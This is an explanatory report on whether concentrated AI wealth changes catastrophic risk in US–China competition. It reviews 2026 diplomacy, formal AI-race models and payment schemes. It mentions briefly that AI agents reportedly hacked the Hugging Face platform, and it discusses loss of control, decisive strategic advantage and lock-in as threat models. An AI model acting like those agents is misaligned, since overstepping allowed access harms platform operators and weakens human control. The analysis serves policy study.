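# Whether economic concentration from AI affects catastrophic risk from great-power competition

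## How AI concentrates wealth, and how rivalry between states could end in catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence may produce very large gains in income and power, and most of them may go to a few countries, companies and people. The United States and China are competing to lead in the technology. Both are great powers, states able to compete for military and economic leadership of the world. Their competition could end in a catastrophe that threatens civilisation or its future, whether through a war between them, a loss of human control over AI, or a lasting seizure of power. Writers on AI policy disagree about how the concentration of gains and this competition are connected, especially whether the competition would become less dangerous if the gains reached more countries.

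A simplified case shows where the two camps disagree. Suppose companies in one country, the leader, earn 80% of the income that AI adds worldwide, and everyone expects their share to grow. A rival great power has lost export markets to them and runs much of its industry on software rented from them. Its government can race, putting money and talent into its own AI systems in the hope of overtaking the leader. It can attack, by sabotaging the leader's data centres or going to war before the gap widens. It can bargain for a share of the gains, offering something like minerals or military restraint in return. Or it can accept second place. Then suppose the leader starts paying the rival a quarter of its AI profits every year. One camp expects the payments to make racing and attacking much less appealing. The other expects the rival's government to choose much as it would have without the money.

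### What "concentration" can mean

The figure of eight dollars in ten measures income, but people who call AI concentrated may also mean ownership or control. A pension fund in Oslo that holds shares in an American AI company receives part of its profits, so income can leave a country while the laboratories and engineers stay. People can also control what a company builds and whom it serves without owning much of it, and founders sometimes hold shares with extra votes. Governments can control a company's sales without owning any shares, most plainly in the chip trade. The US government decides which products may go to China from Nvidia, the American firm whose processors train many of the largest AI models. In November 2026 the most advanced chip it allowed was the H200, and only with a licence, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that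 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Capability, meaning what a country's companies and armed forces can build and run, can spread even when income does not. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in late 2024 and early 2025 for anyone to download, which spread capability well beyond its paying customers. American limits on chip exports had been in force for more than two years by then. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay hostile to those limits, treats the two releases as proof that Chinese firms could build advanced models in spite of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, thought in May 2025 that observers had overrated DeepSeek, but that it might come closer to the leaders if it had unlimited computing power. On either reading, the number of good chips in a country only loosely predicts the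 quality of its models.

The capability to produce AI is also divided among countries. American firms design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, partly with Dutch and Japanese machinery. China dominates the supply of rare earths and several other minerals that electronics manufacturers need, and in 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting their export. A country can therefore take most of the profit from AI and still depend on its rival, or on an island its rival claims, for the minerals and chips needed to produce it.

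Defence ministries worry most about military capability, but how closely it follows commercial success is disputed. American export controls rest on the premise that advanced chips sold to Chinese companies will end up serving the Chinese armed forces. According to The Cairo Review essay, the Chinese companies that build the most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That describes the companies' customers in 2025. How they would respond to a government order is uncertain, as it is for American companies.

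All of these quantities can be concentrated between countries, when AI income, ownership or capability gathers in one or a few states, or within a country, when income, ownership or control gathers in a few companies or people. One kind of concentration can fall while the other rises or stays the same. If China caught up with the United States by putting all its resources behind one national champion, concentration between the two countries would fall and concentration within China would rise. If an American court broke up the largest AI company in the United States, concentration within the country would fall, but its lead over China might not change.

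Proposals to share the benefits of AI differ in whether they transfer income or capability. A payment out of profits transfers only income, while a shipment of chips transfers capability and may lead to income years later, if at all. Someone who favours the payment may therefore not disagree with someone who objects to the shipment.

### Three routes from rivalry to catastrophe

The least dramatic way rivalry could lead to catastrophe is through haste. A developer that wants to be first can shorten its safety tests, release a system it does not yet understand, or let the system act with less supervision. These shortcuts become more dangerous as the technology approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do, because such a system might act against its makers' wishes in ways they could no longer stop. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic,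 warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He has since called for limits on China's access to chips, which the Cairo Review essay presents as a reversal.

Rivalry between states could end in catastrophe even if no one wants it to. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state weekly Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes a loop in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then persuades Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. If each side assumes that its own restraint would only let the other pull ahead, speeding up looks sensible to both. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study how strong this pressure is and what it depends on. Bessent does not think it takes away the companies'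 freedom to choose. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that in September 2026 he said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", after blaming OpenAI's management for an incident in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI software platform Hugging Face.

Loss of control could also happen without any rivalry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than them in every field. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as urging AI researchers to leave the "default path". His worry is about where the technology leads. This section concerns the narrower risk that rivalry makes an accident more likely by taking away the time for precautions.

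Armies, like laboratories, can rush to adopt AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an opponent. Under wartime pressure, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone has determined beforehand which decisions people must make. Liao also conceded that the field still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or prolong a war, so this version of the argument rests more on plausibility than on worked cases.

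The side that is falling behind might also start a preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, answers a blow that the attacker believes to be imminent, though writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both. The Cairo Review essay argues that as the two countries near AGI, neither will know quite how close the other is, and that this uncertainty could lead a government to consider cyberattacks or physical strikes on the data centres that train the most advanced models. It also argues that if leaders in Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI on chips from TSMC, they might move against Taiwan when they would not otherwise have done so. No government has announced such a plan, and the essay offers the scenario as a warning that governments may act on their beliefs about who is ahead. A separate literature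 examines why a fast shift in power could lead to war even between states with plenty to share.

In the third route, one side wins and uses its lead to dominate the others, which could happen without an accident or a war. A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Cairo Review essay reports that many policymakers in Washington assume the country whose company first reaches AGI will gain such an advantage, but it describes both the timing and the consequences as speculative. The winner might be a state, or it might be the handful of people inside a state who command its AI systems, in which case their fellow citizens would be among the losers. If nobody could ever reverse the result, it would be a case of lock-in, where a distribution of power or a set of values becomes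 permanent or nearly so.

The three routes reinforce one another, since fear of domination is a large part of what would move a government to race or to attack. They also depend on different gaps between the rivals. On the usual account, a race is most intense when both sides think they can win it. A state is tempted to attack preventively when it sees itself falling behind, and domination becomes possible only when one side is far ahead. A change in economic concentration between countries could therefore reduce one danger while increasing another, so anyone judging "the risk from rivalry" as a whole has to specify which danger they mean.

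### The two claims

Some argue that spreading AI's gains more widely would make great-power competition less likely to end in catastrophe. Most proposals are for benefit sharing, which means giving other countries part of AI's profits, access to AI systems, or the resources to build them. Others argue that sharing would change great powers' behaviour very little, or would create new dangers that outweigh the ones it removed.

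The two sides disagree about whether a rival government would choose differently among racing, attacking, bargaining and accepting if its share of the gains from AI rose while its military position stayed the same. They also disagree about whether a government that answers to a few very rich companies or people takes greater risks abroad than other governments do. Neither side's position depends on whether the concentration is fair. A person could think it unjust for a few companies to collect most of the income from AI and still doubt that this makes war more likely, or could think it fair and still expect it to make war more likely.

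### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

Both governments assume that the United States leads in AI, but estimates of the gap depend on who is speaking and about what. On 26 September 2026 President Donald Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people put it at two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These are a politician's estimates, not based on any published measurement, and Trump gave them as his reason for refusing to open American AI to China. In November Bessent described China as "probably many years behind" in chips. A country can be years behind in making processors but much closer in the models it trains on them.

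American policy aims to keep that lead. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules. By late 2026 it was licensing the H200, but Bessent said there were few Chinese orders and took this as a sign that China was trying to build its own supply. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without buying the chips. Bessent called the American lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that, he said, attackers were already using.

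Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times, first in Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in Chinese purchases of American farm products, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI.

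That dialogue began in September as part of the trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, China's commerce ministry said the two countries first discussed AI during the eighth round of economic consultations. Bessent, who had met Vice Premier He Lifeng, spoke of a formal dialogue with an "incident line" for AI safety emergencies. He wanted the two sides to then agree on the leading dangers, and named uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

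The leaders approved this during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. Its seventh point establishes a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November, and commits both countries to a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) matches on all of this. The main difference is that it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A separate paragraph of the Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

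None of the eight points limits what either country may build, and none gives China a share in American AI or the United States a share in Chinese AI. The summit's economic deals included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly on things like farm products and holiday decorations. The Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive" goods, a category that excludes the advanced chips at the centre of the dispute. As Xi went home, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" on AI, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That is hard to reconcile with Beijing Review's account of the same talks, in which the two presidents agreed that their countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other.

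Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) called a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety so that the technology always stays under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

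Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". VOA did not find this understanding in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments also still have to settle which operations count as major.

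The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the meeting, as the chip dispute continued, and that China's suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to resume later that month. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The two presidents expect to meet once more before then, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

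## How the gap between winning and losing affects safety in an AI race

A developer that would lose everything by coming second has more reason to skip safety tests than one guaranteed a share of the proceeds. Most arguments for sharing AI's gains between rivals rest on that intuition, which economists and political scientists have developed in formal models. Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. The report examines how careful competing teams will be when each wants to build the first very powerful AI.

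"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race in which safety depends heavily on enmity, e, which measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. The scale runs from 0, where a team does not mind who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Because enmity is a difference between two payoffs, it can be increased by a winner-take-all market as well as by hatred. If a payment can reduce that difference, the model can be used to estimate how much the payment would improve safety.

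### The race when nobody knows who is ahead

In the model, n teams (companies or states) compete. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, everyone suffers a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster.

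The number μ sets how much talent and resources matter compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution will seldom change who wins, but if μ is 0.5, a weak and careless team can easily beat a strong and careful one.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Since the teams are identical in what they know, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One team could then lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

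Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. When it wins a race that a rival would otherwise have won, it expects s instead of s(1 − e), a gain of se. The benefit of trimming is therefore εse/μ. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost balance:

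se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety and the probability of disaster is zero. Otherwise, the probability is 1 − μ/(en).

With two rivals, μ = 0.5 and enmity e = 1, each rival chooses a safety level of s = 0.25, and the risk is 75%. The risk falls to 50% at e = 0.5 and to zero at e = 0.25.

Nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China, so these percentages show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts. The 75% also assumes that a team considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, so it has little to lose by taking risks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption in its own model but says it is probably unrealistic, because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Enmity somewhat below 1 could still be very dangerous. *Superintelligence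 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

In the formula, the risk also depends on the number of teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Even in a model this simple, concentration has no single effect on safety. In this version, gathering capability in fewer hands makes an accident less likely, while leaving all the gains with the winner makes it more likely.

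### What a payment from the winner would change

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They do not model payments. The illustrative figures below extend their derivation and do not come from their paper.

Let the winner of a successful race keep a and the loser receive b. Winning in place of a rival is now worth s(a − b), and a disaster costs a team that would have won anyway a. The same balancing of benefit and cost gives

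s = μa/(n(a − b)).

Setting a = 1 and b = 1 − e brings back the original formula. With two rivals, μ = 0.5 and e = 1, a payment from the winner to the loser has these effects:

| Payment | Winner keeps | Loser receives | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |

Giving the loser a tenth of the prize barely improves safety. Giving the loser a quarter raises safety by 12.5 percentage points, and increasing that share to 40% adds another 37.5 points. Safety depends on the gap between winning and losing as a proportion of what the winner keeps, and that proportion shrinks slowly until the two payoffs are nearly equal.

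Small payments reduce the risk much more when the rivals are less hostile to begin with. At e = 0.5, a payment of 0.1 cuts the risk from 50% to 25%. This is a problem for advocates of benefit sharing, because a modest payment helps least between the most hostile rivals, where it is needed most.

The table overstates the effect of payments in other ways too. It assumes the winner can share the whole prize. If half of the prize is money and the other half is military dominance, an equal split of the money transfers only 0.25 of the prize, and the risk stays at 62.5%. The table also assumes that both sides promise to share. If one side promises a quarter of its winnings while the other would keep everything, the risk falls only to about 70%, since the side that made the promise would still get nothing by losing. Finally, governments must accept money as compensation for coming second, which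 depends on whether states want to have enough or to have more than their rivals.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, which costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed first keeps most of its value and the follower gets a share S. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same loss D. Because D is the same for both, it drops out when a state compares leading with following, so a larger D does not deter either state from deploying first. A state wants to lead as soon as the value of AGI exceeds I/(π(1 − 2S)), and that threshold rises without limit as S approaches one half.

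Tan then works out the share that would stop the states from deploying earlier than a planner who counted both countries' losses:

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

If the odds of safety are even and the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the investment, S* is about 45%, and it rises towards 50% as the catastrophe gets worse. So in both models, a near-equal split makes a race between bitter rivals much safer, but a token share has little effect.

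Tan's claim that the size of the disaster is irrelevant is more doubtful. Each state in the model assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely. If the rival might wait too, waiting can lower that chance, and the size of the disaster matters.

### When each side can see the other's lead

Washington and Beijing know something about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. In that case, the leader's level of safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ.

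If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Since a successful AI is worth 1 to the laggard, that level is also roughly its expected payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can raise its own safety until the laggard is indifferent between the two:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e.

If the leader were any more cautious, the laggard would cut corners to overtake it. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can maintain complete safety.

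If enmity (e) is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.4. But if the same measure also halved the lead to 0.1, safety would stay at 0.2. A shipment of chips could easily have this effect, because it may make the recipient friendlier and certainly makes it more capable.

Cash has the same weakness if the recipient can spend it on the race. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, a promised payment of 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.3. But if the laggard borrows against that promise to build data centres and narrows the lead to 0.13, safety falls back to about 0.2.

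Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous than the first calculation suggested. With two rivals and μ = 0.5, enmity of 0.25 eliminates the risk only if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 73%. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%. Lower enmity still reduces the risk in both of these cases, but by much less. Teams cut corners when they learn that they are weak or that the race is close, and they would have stayed careful without that information.

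A commanding lead is the safest position in this part of the model, because the laggard has too little chance of winning to justify taking risks. But the model includes only accidents, not the harm a leader so far ahead might later do to everyone else.

### Luck, and laggards with a chance

In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a probability of winning. It adds a decisiveness parameter, which sets how reliably a better score leads to victory. At a decisiveness of 5, a lead of 0.2 in the score wins about 73% of the time, and at 10 it wins about 88%. The original rule is the limit where decisiveness is infinite.

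An AI race is more decisive when its outcome depends less on luck, and more decisive races are mostly more dangerous. When luck largely determines the winner, skipping a safety test barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states keep their precautions even when they would hate to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know their rivals' capabilities, risk rises with decisiveness unless risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at infinite decisiveness than when luck alone determines the winner. Whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer also depends on decisiveness. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

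Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important work on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and American spending on the bomb was climbing steeply. The pattern fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity and decisiveness rose together and their effects can't be separated.

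Emery-Xu and colleagues also distinguish two sources of enmity. One is existing rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is the size of the power shift that the technology brings. Even bitter enemies do not risk catastrophe for a slightly better fighter jet. A payment can compensate a state for losing, but it does not reduce the military advantage that the winner gains.

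In the models discussed so far, everyone chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time, in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Such a game can have several equilibria, and the paper analyzes the least risky one. Most of the quantities in the model can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Higher enmity, however, either raises the risk or has no effect.

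The effect of a gap between the rivals depends on their enmity and the laggard's chance of success. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that the laggard will leave the risky technology alone until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of success with what it already has, a wider gap is more dangerous, because the laggard gambles now in case it doesn't get another chance. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. If the runner were level with the leader, they could hope to win without cheating.

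This complicates the advice that seemed to follow from s = Δ/e, where narrowing the lead always reduces safety. Under high enmity, help that makes a capable competitor of a laggard with no real chance of winning raises the risk, and further help that brings it level with the leader may lower the risk again. To predict the effect of its help, a donor would have to know how far behind the recipient was. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a different kind of transfer, in which the laggard receives technology in return for giving up the race.

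Safety research can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and each attempt to use the most powerful version of the technology carries some chance of disaster. When that chance is above about 20% and one state is behind, neither state uses a technology it has not mastered. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can build. Research that cut the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous. Further improvements past that point help, and they start to help sooner when enmity is higher, because more hostile states would have taken the risk anyway.

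There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a repeated game. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Neither preregistered effect appeared. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make people play significantly more safely, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

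In analyses added afterwards, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players did respond to their opponent. Players chose the unsafe move more often after the other player had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. The evidence that being behind mattered is weak, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Another limitation is that setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. The experimenters also never varied the gap between winning and losing, so the result supports the idea of the frustrated laggard but doesn't show whether sharing the prize would make laggards take fewer risks.

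### When a smaller prize makes a pause possible

Governments may have to choose between racing and pausing, rather than choosing a level of safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each either race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work) or pause to make it as safe as possible. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. They based the 15% on their own reading of surveys in which researchers' answers varied widely.

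A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, the part of the gains that only the first to succeed obtains. W plays the same role as enmity in the older models. The important difference is that the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be larger than 1, so a state can regard a catastrophe as far worse than losing to its rival. Under Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs, this is impossible when enmity is at its maximum.

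Pausing becomes a state's best choice once C passes a threshold, and the appendix gives a formula for each case. If the rival is pausing, the threshold is

C = (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

Here s is 0.85, the safety of a racing state, and Q is the probability that the rival would win if both sides made the same choice. B measures how much speed a state gains by racing: it is 1 − s divided by a number for technological uncertainty. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity.) If the rival is racing, the threshold is higher, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose:

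C = (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Both thresholds are W times a constant, minus 1, so any cut in the winner's advantage lowers them. With uncertainty at 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues use, the formulas give these results:

| Situation | Threshold for C at W = 1 | Threshold for C at W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, the other side pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal rivals, the other side races | 8.9 | 5.9 |
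| Laggard 0.2 behind, the leader pauses | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Between equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, a mutual pause is stable only if both governments think losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value, this threshold falls to 0.8, so a pause could hold under a much wider range of views. Getting a state to stop while its rival keeps racing is much harder in either case, so a mutual pause would still depend on each side trusting the other or verifying that it has stopped.

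The last row shows that the state that is behind would be more likely to break a pause. It has more to gain from racing ahead while the leader pauses, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will stop. With the same gap, the leader would join a mutual pause however harmful a catastrophe would be, because it expects to win anyway. If sharing has a role in this model, it is mainly to persuade the state that is behind to pause.

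These numbers depend on the assumed 15% risk from racing. If the risk were 5%, the threshold between equal rivals at W = 1 would be 2.9 instead of 1.6. C is the cost as a government perceives it. Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that this perceived cost is rising, but concern among researchers and voters doesn't mean that a head of government is willing to stop.

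According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, making defeat milder could also weaken an agreement. If a state no longer considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, breaking the agreement could become somewhat more tempting, particularly when catastrophe is unlikely, because the state would lose less if it raced and lost. This effect can only be small in Roussel and colleagues' model, because one state eventually wins even when both pause, so a milder defeat improves the prospects of pausing as well as those of racing. If an agreement left neither state dominant, a milder defeat would improve only the prospects of racing.

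### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Even if competitors shared the prize perfectly, they would still have a reason to hurry, because each bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this reason from the incentive to win the prize. In the paper, three companies go through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, it lasts 69 months and the probability is about 4%.

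If the contest for the prize is removed first and the unshared harm second, the contest accounts for more than 90% of the difference. That share depends on the order, and averaging over both orders reduces it to 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average is 44%. On these figures, the prize accounts for roughly half of the extra danger, which would make it an important target for policy, though addressing it alone would leave much of the danger in place.

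Gan takes the 18-month and 75% figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research. Impatience and unshared harm cannot explain such a high share, so Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest. Much of the contest's importance in the model therefore comes from the assumed speed. The competitors are also companies seeking commercial leadership, and the model gives no basis for judging whether a contest between governments would be stronger or weaker.

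### What the models take for granted

Most of this work treats a state as a single actor with one set of payoffs. In practice, a company's managers decide how long to test a system, while a benefit-sharing payment from abroad might go to a finance ministry. The government could use regulation to pass the change in incentives on to its companies, or it could keep the money and leave them racing one another. Roussel and colleagues mention a related problem, that a governing party facing an election every four years may choose something its country would regret.

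Most of the models also end once one side succeeds and the loser receives its consolation payoff. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption slightly by letting the eventual loser run dangerous tests of its own. Both sides then invest less in safety when enmity is high, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence. If it can, succeeding first is worth less than in the models, and states have less reason to rush. But the danger also continues after the first success, and a payment to the loser may help finance the second attempt.

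The transfer calculation also assumes that a payment can change the payoffs, that a unit of money is worth the same to the loser as to the winner, and that the payment arrives. A winner with an overwhelming lead might decline to pay. If its rival expects this before the race, the rival will treat b as zero, whatever payment the treaty requires, and choose its precautions accordingly.

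## Whether states want enough, or more than their rivals

A payment from the winner of an AI race can change the loser's behaviour only if the loser's government wants what the money buys. A government that mostly wants richer citizens and better hospitals might gladly take a tenth of an enormous prize, but one that mostly wants not to be weaker than its rival might see the same offer as a defeat, because the rival keeps nine times as much. The race models represent both attitudes with one number, enmity, and do not establish which attitude governments hold.

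### The argument from abundance

People who expect governments to settle for a share reason roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will multiply the world's resources many times over, not by a few per cent.
2. Most goals are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources fully meets them and more adds little.
3. A modest share of the new resources, if it is certain, is therefore worth nearly as much as all of them.
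4. An attempt to take everything might fail and leave a state with nothing new, or start a war that destroys what it already has.

A government that accepts all four would be irrational to gamble for everything.

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He begins with two parties that each hold one unit of a fixed stock of resources, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by half, to three units, and one party takes 90%, the other has 0.3 units, less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, to 2,000 units, a 10% share is 200 units. Drexler calls the outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody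 worse off. He says the global poor would then have orbital spacecraft, while billionaires would still be richer and would build starships.

Drexler assumes that value rises with the logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. Under this assumption, a state still benefits from taking a larger share. Going from half of the total to nine-tenths multiplies its holdings by 1.8, which adds 0.26 on a base-10 scale whatever the size of the total. But as the total grows, this extra value becomes smaller relative to what the state would gain with half. For a state that starts with one unit, taking nine-tenths of a three-unit total instead of half more than doubles its improvement on its starting point, from 0.18 to 0.43. When the total is 2,000 units, it raises the improvement from 3.0 to 3.26, or about 9%.

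So a state that could take nine-tenths without risk would have as much reason to do it as before. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, Drexler's claim that greed creates conflict that a fairer aim would avoid. He argues that trying to take everything has negative value once a state accounts for that risk.

His 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that someone living on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about doubling it, while someone about to receive $100 million would care much less about getting $200 million instead. The logarithmic model rates the two doublings equally. The essay concedes that this psychological effect helps only if decision-makers face a single huge gain. If AI income arrives in annual instalments, each one will look more like the case of 50% growth, where taking most of it is worthwhile.

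### A test with numbers

Suppose two states hold one unit each and AI adds 1,000. One of them can have a sure 100, with the rest going to its rival, or an even chance of getting all 1,000 or nothing. These illustrative figures show how it would rate the two options, depending on what it values:

| What the state values | Sure 100 | Even chance of 1,000 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A satiable goal that 50 units fully meet | 100% met | 51% met |
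| The logarithm of its holdings (base 10) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Its holdings, unit for unit | 101 | 501 |
| Its share of the two states' total | 10% | 50% |

The first two states take the sure share and the last two gamble. A state with logarithmic value would accept as little as 31 units instead of the coin toss, and would turn down the sure 100 only if it thought its chance of winning was better than two in three. A state that counts units or its share of the total would accept no less than 500.

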